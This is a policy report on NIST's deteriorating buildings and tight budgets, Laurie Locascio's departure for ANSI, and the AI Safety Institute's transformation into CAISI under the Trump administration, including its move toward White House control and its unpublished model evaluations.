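NIST's main campuses, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, were built after the Second World War. NIST hired the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government, to inspect them. The Academies reported in early 2023 that about 63% of NIST's research facilities did not meet federal standards for building conditions.

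Locascio (2024), in *Testimony of Dr. Laurie Locascio*, cited that figure and gave examples of the problems. Leaking roofs had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars. Power failures and surges had damaged equipment at a Boulder laboratory that develops energy-saving electronics. In Gaithersburg, NIST had suspended a radiation calibration service because it could not control conditions in the building.

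The Academies estimated that repairs and modernisation would cost between $5 billion and $6.6 billion over 12 years, or at least $420 million a year. For FY 2024 Congress granted $87.8 million, of which $54.6 million went to recurring annual costs. In FY 2023 it had earmarked $332.3 million for building projects outside NIST, more than two and a half times what it gave NIST for its own buildings. By then NIST had put off more than $1.1 billion of maintenance, which exceeded its annual research budget.

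The poor condition of NIST's buildings probably did less harm to its work on AI than to its physics or chemistry. A team testing a language model needs computers, electricity and a fast network, but not a room with steady temperature and humidity. None of Locascio's examples of damage involved AI, though she said part of the $133.2 million requested for repairs would modernise NIST's computer networks, which AI research would need. The bigger risk for the AI work was that Congress, if it was unwilling to spend more on NIST, would have to choose between hiring AI testers and repairing buildings.

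### Who was to blame?

Lucas and Lofgren agreed that NIST was overstretched but gave different reasons. Lucas (2024), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, said the agency's resources were "spread exceptionally thin" and worried that the duties in Biden's executive order would draw attention away from its core programmes. Lofgren blamed Congress, which had relied on NIST for several national priorities and then cut its budget. Bonamici said Congress kept giving the agency prominent responsibilities, but "we have failed to provide the agency with the resources that it ...".

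The institute's funding supports Lucas's concern, since every dollar that NIST moved to it came from other research. But NIST could move at most $10 million, while Congress had cut $33 million from the same budget, so the cut did more damage to NIST's other research than the institute could have done. Lucas's argument also applies only to the newer tasks, because his committee had written the law that required the AI RMF, and he praised the framework.

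Bonamici's version also has a weakness. Congress assigned NIST the framework and the CHIPS program, but most of the AI tasks that strained the agency in 2024 came from the President, who had no power to fund them. Lucas, Lofgren and Bonamici could not have fixed the problem from the Science Committee, which can write NIST's duties into law but, as Lofgren acknowledged in 2023, does not control the agency's appropriations.

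## Why did she leave, and what happened to the AI work afterwards?

Locascio left to run the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a job she accepted before the 2024 presidential election. The Trump administration kept AI testing at NIST but renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it a more competitive purpose. By late 2026 the White House was taking closer control of it.

### The move to ANSI

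In October 2023, ANSI announced that Joe Bhatia, its chief executive for almost two decades, would retire on 31 December 2024 and that its board would search for a successor (ANSI, 2023). The board elected Locascio on 7 October 2024 and announced her appointment the next day (ANSI, *Dr. Laurie E. Locascio Named President and CEO*, 2024). The presidential election was still four weeks away, so Trump's victory cannot explain her decision to leave.

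Locascio gave no reason for leaving beyond her regard for her new employer. She said she had "the deepest respect for ANSI, its mission, and its people" and was "thrilled" to lead it. She did not mention NIST's budget or the election in her statement.

She stayed at NIST through the autumn, as the Commerce Department confirmed in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST director to exit in January* (2024). She was still director when the AI Safety Institute published its tests of Claude and o1. Sources disagree about her last day. A NIST newsletter (2025) gives 28 December, Wikipedia gives 31 December, and Axios reported that she stepped down in January.

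### Acting directors

Charles Romine, a mathematician who had run NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, became acting director. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2025) dates his appointment from 1 January 2025. By February Craig Burkhardt, the Commerce Department's chief counsel for technology from 2003 to 2006, had replaced him. Axios calculated that Burkhardt could serve as acting director until about August, but Trump did not nominate a permanent director until October.

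Acting officials also held other senior posts. Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, listed seven leadership changes that June. Six of the seven people were in acting roles, including the chief financial officer, the chief counsel and the head of the office that coordinates NIST's work on standards.

Trump's nominee was Arvind Raman, dean of engineering at Purdue University and a specialist in microscopes that image materials at the nanoscale. He had often worked with NIST researchers but had never held a federal job (ANSI, *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director*, 2026). At his hearing in March 2026, he pledged to carry out the administration's AI Action Plan (Zhang, *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee*, 2026). The Senate confirmed him on 18 May, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick swore him in on 30 June (NIST, 2026). By then NIST had gone almost a year and a half without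 a permanent director, during which Lutnick and the White House made the main decisions about its AI work.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Trump rescinded Biden's AI executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal ended the tasks and deadlines that the order had given NIST. It did not withdraw the guidance NIST had already published or change the legal basis of the AI RMF, which Congress had required by statute.

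The AI Safety Institute had less protection because no statute had created it. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, had left by early February, after about a year. Axios reported that the institute's staff would miss that month's AI summit in Paris and that NIST's work under the former order was "waning".

In June 2025 Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Burkhardt told NIST's outside advisers that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems and for joint research on them. It would remain inside NIST and work with the agency's other AI programmes. Little of this was new, since companies' participation was still voluntary and Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already made the institute the government's main contact for testing frontier models.

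The administration changed the centre's purpose more than its work. Kelly had justified testing by arguing that safety leads to trust, which leads to adoption. In a June 2026 budget presentation, Szakal and a colleague described CAISI's aims as faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". CAISI would still test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, as the institute had, but it would also analyse advanced Chinese models and their vulnerabilities.

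It had already published a report in autumn 2025 on the national security implications of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, praised the report at a House hearing in January 2026 (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). The report may well be accurate, but foreign readers have some reason to discount an assessment of a Chinese company by a body that is supposed to help American companies beat it.

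CAISI had support from both parties. At the same hearing, Obernolte said a forthcoming bill would write the centre into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to abolish or redirect it. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed the administration's continued support for the centre, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026).

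### The AI RMF and NIST's other AI work

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. That instruction did not change the framework's four functions, and a bank could still use them to check whether its lending model treated some districts unfairly.

But it did relate to what Locascio had singled out in 2023 as the framework's distinctive feature, its attention to people, including bias and fairness. If the framework had fewer references to social effects, fewer companies would presumably look for them.

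It is still hard to tell how many organisations use the AI RMF, a question Locascio could not answer in 2023. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations wrote to House appropriators and cited the framework's "widespread adoption" (ARI, 2026). The letter gave no figures and was meant to win more money for NIST, so it is little evidence of how many organisations use the framework.

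NIST also continued its AI work outside CAISI. In spring 2026, ANSI (2026) reported in its Chinese newsletter that NIST would write a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. This resembles NIST's long-running tests of speech transcription. Developers who have not seen the data cannot train their models on the answers.

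NIST (2026) announced in August that it was joining the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme to use AI, federal data and supercomputers to speed up research. NIST would take part through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure.

### The White House and the testing centre

CAISI had three heads in 2026. A new director started in April and lost the job within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Raman became acting director while also running NIST, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

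Lutnick had meanwhile invited Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to both men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

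Trump declared in September 2026 that AI would officially be called "Super Intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

CAISI still evaluates advanced models and has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before release, but very little of this work is visible to outsiders. The White House completed the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In 2024 the institute had published its results for Claude and o1.

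ABC News reported that critics of the closer ties to the White House feared officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. The second argument has some merit, because NIST has always relied on others to act on its guidance, and the White House can direct federal agencies.

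Locascio's account of an episode in her own career supports the critics, although she was not talking about CAISI. In *Who Sets the Standard?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she explained that public health officials and forensic investigators disagreed about how to handle samples after the anthrax attacks of 2001. They needed someone neutral to lead the writing of a standard, and they chose Locascio, then at NIST, because NIST had taken no part in the response. CAISI will find it harder to claim the same neutrality if its senior staff report to the officials who promote American AI. Publishing its results would allay much of the concern, since outside researchers could then check them.

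### Budgets and staff since 2025

Representative Haley Stevens said at the January 2026 hearing that the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million in FY 2026 and eliminating about 500 jobs. Congress refused and increased the budget. As in FY 2024, earmarks make the total misleading. The table uses the figures in the June 2026 presentation.

| $ million | FY 2025 granted | FY 2026 granted | FY 2027 requested | FY 2027 House bill |
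|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 0 | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks for construction elsewhere | 0 | 257.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| **All accounts** | **1,157.0** | **1,847.1** | **854.0** | **1,299.8** |
| **All accounts, excluding earmarks** | **1,157.0** | **1,183.9** | **854.0** | **1,025.2** |

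NIST's total budget rose by 60% in FY 2026, but almost all of the increase went to projects outside the agency. Without earmarks, the budget rose by about 2%, and that money went to buildings. Funding for NIST's own research fell by $13.3 million.

For FY 2027 the President asked to cut research by another $114.7 million, or almost 14%. The House bill puts $1 billion in the research account, far more than he requested, but after earmarks NIST's laboratories would get slightly less than his request. The House rejected his plan to end the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which costs $175 million a year.

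AI fared better than most of NIST's other research. According to ARI's letter, Congress set aside $55 million for it in FY 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, though NIST put CAISI's funding at $11.0 million. The President requested $28.0 million for the centre for FY 2027, still less than the $40.1 million Biden had sought for the AI Safety Institute in FY 2025. ABC News put the centre's current budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

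Kratsios told the House hearing that the administration had protected AI even while trying to "right-size" the budget. The request supports his claim, but the money would come from the rest of NIST. If Congress passed the House's research figure and gave CAISI the full $28 million, NIST would have about 16% less for all its other research than in FY 2026.

The number of people NIST has lost is less clear. The 500 jobs Stevens cited come from a budget proposal that Congress rejected, not from a count of departures. She said "we're losing talent and institutional knowledge", and ABC News reported departures from the testing centre, but neither gave a number.

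### What Locascio has said at ANSI

Locascio's view of AI standards has changed little since she left government, though she now puts more emphasis on sales. In office she argued that people would not adopt technology they did not trust. At an ANSI conference in July 2026 she called standards "the connective tissue that lets an AI system be evaluated", which in turn lets customers buy and investors commit money, according to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026).

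She has talked more about competition. In October 2025, she told an audience that standards are "the backbone of competitiveness" (Beard, 2025, *Former NIST Director Locascio emphasizes importance of standards in innovation*). In her 2026 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, she explained that a company benefits when its own idea becomes the standard because it already has products that comply and suppliers who can make the parts, so it can sell while its rivals are still redesigning their products.

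In the same interview, Locascio called China "our biggest competitor globally" and said that every engineering student there must learn about standards. She also accused unnamed countries of "flooding the standards field" with proposals that served their politics and were perhaps not technically sound. The new national strategy that ANSI launched that January includes defending international standards against "geopolitical manipulation" (ANSI, 2026).

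This is consistent with what she told Congress in 2023, when she warned about autocratic values in AI standards but wanted China to stay in the international bodies. She still expects American delegations to persuade China, France, Germany and others in organisations where each country has one vote, and she said she could accept losing a fair argument. She also wants those delegations to promote American technology, so her objection is to how some countries compete rather than to competition itself.

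Locascio does not appear to have commented publicly on NIST's budget since leaving, although she warned in 2024 against deeper cuts. She no longer has to answer to Congress for the agency's spending, and ANSI's members include government agencies, so her silence is weak evidence of what she thinks. But further cuts would make it harder for NIST to send the experts she wants at international negotiations.
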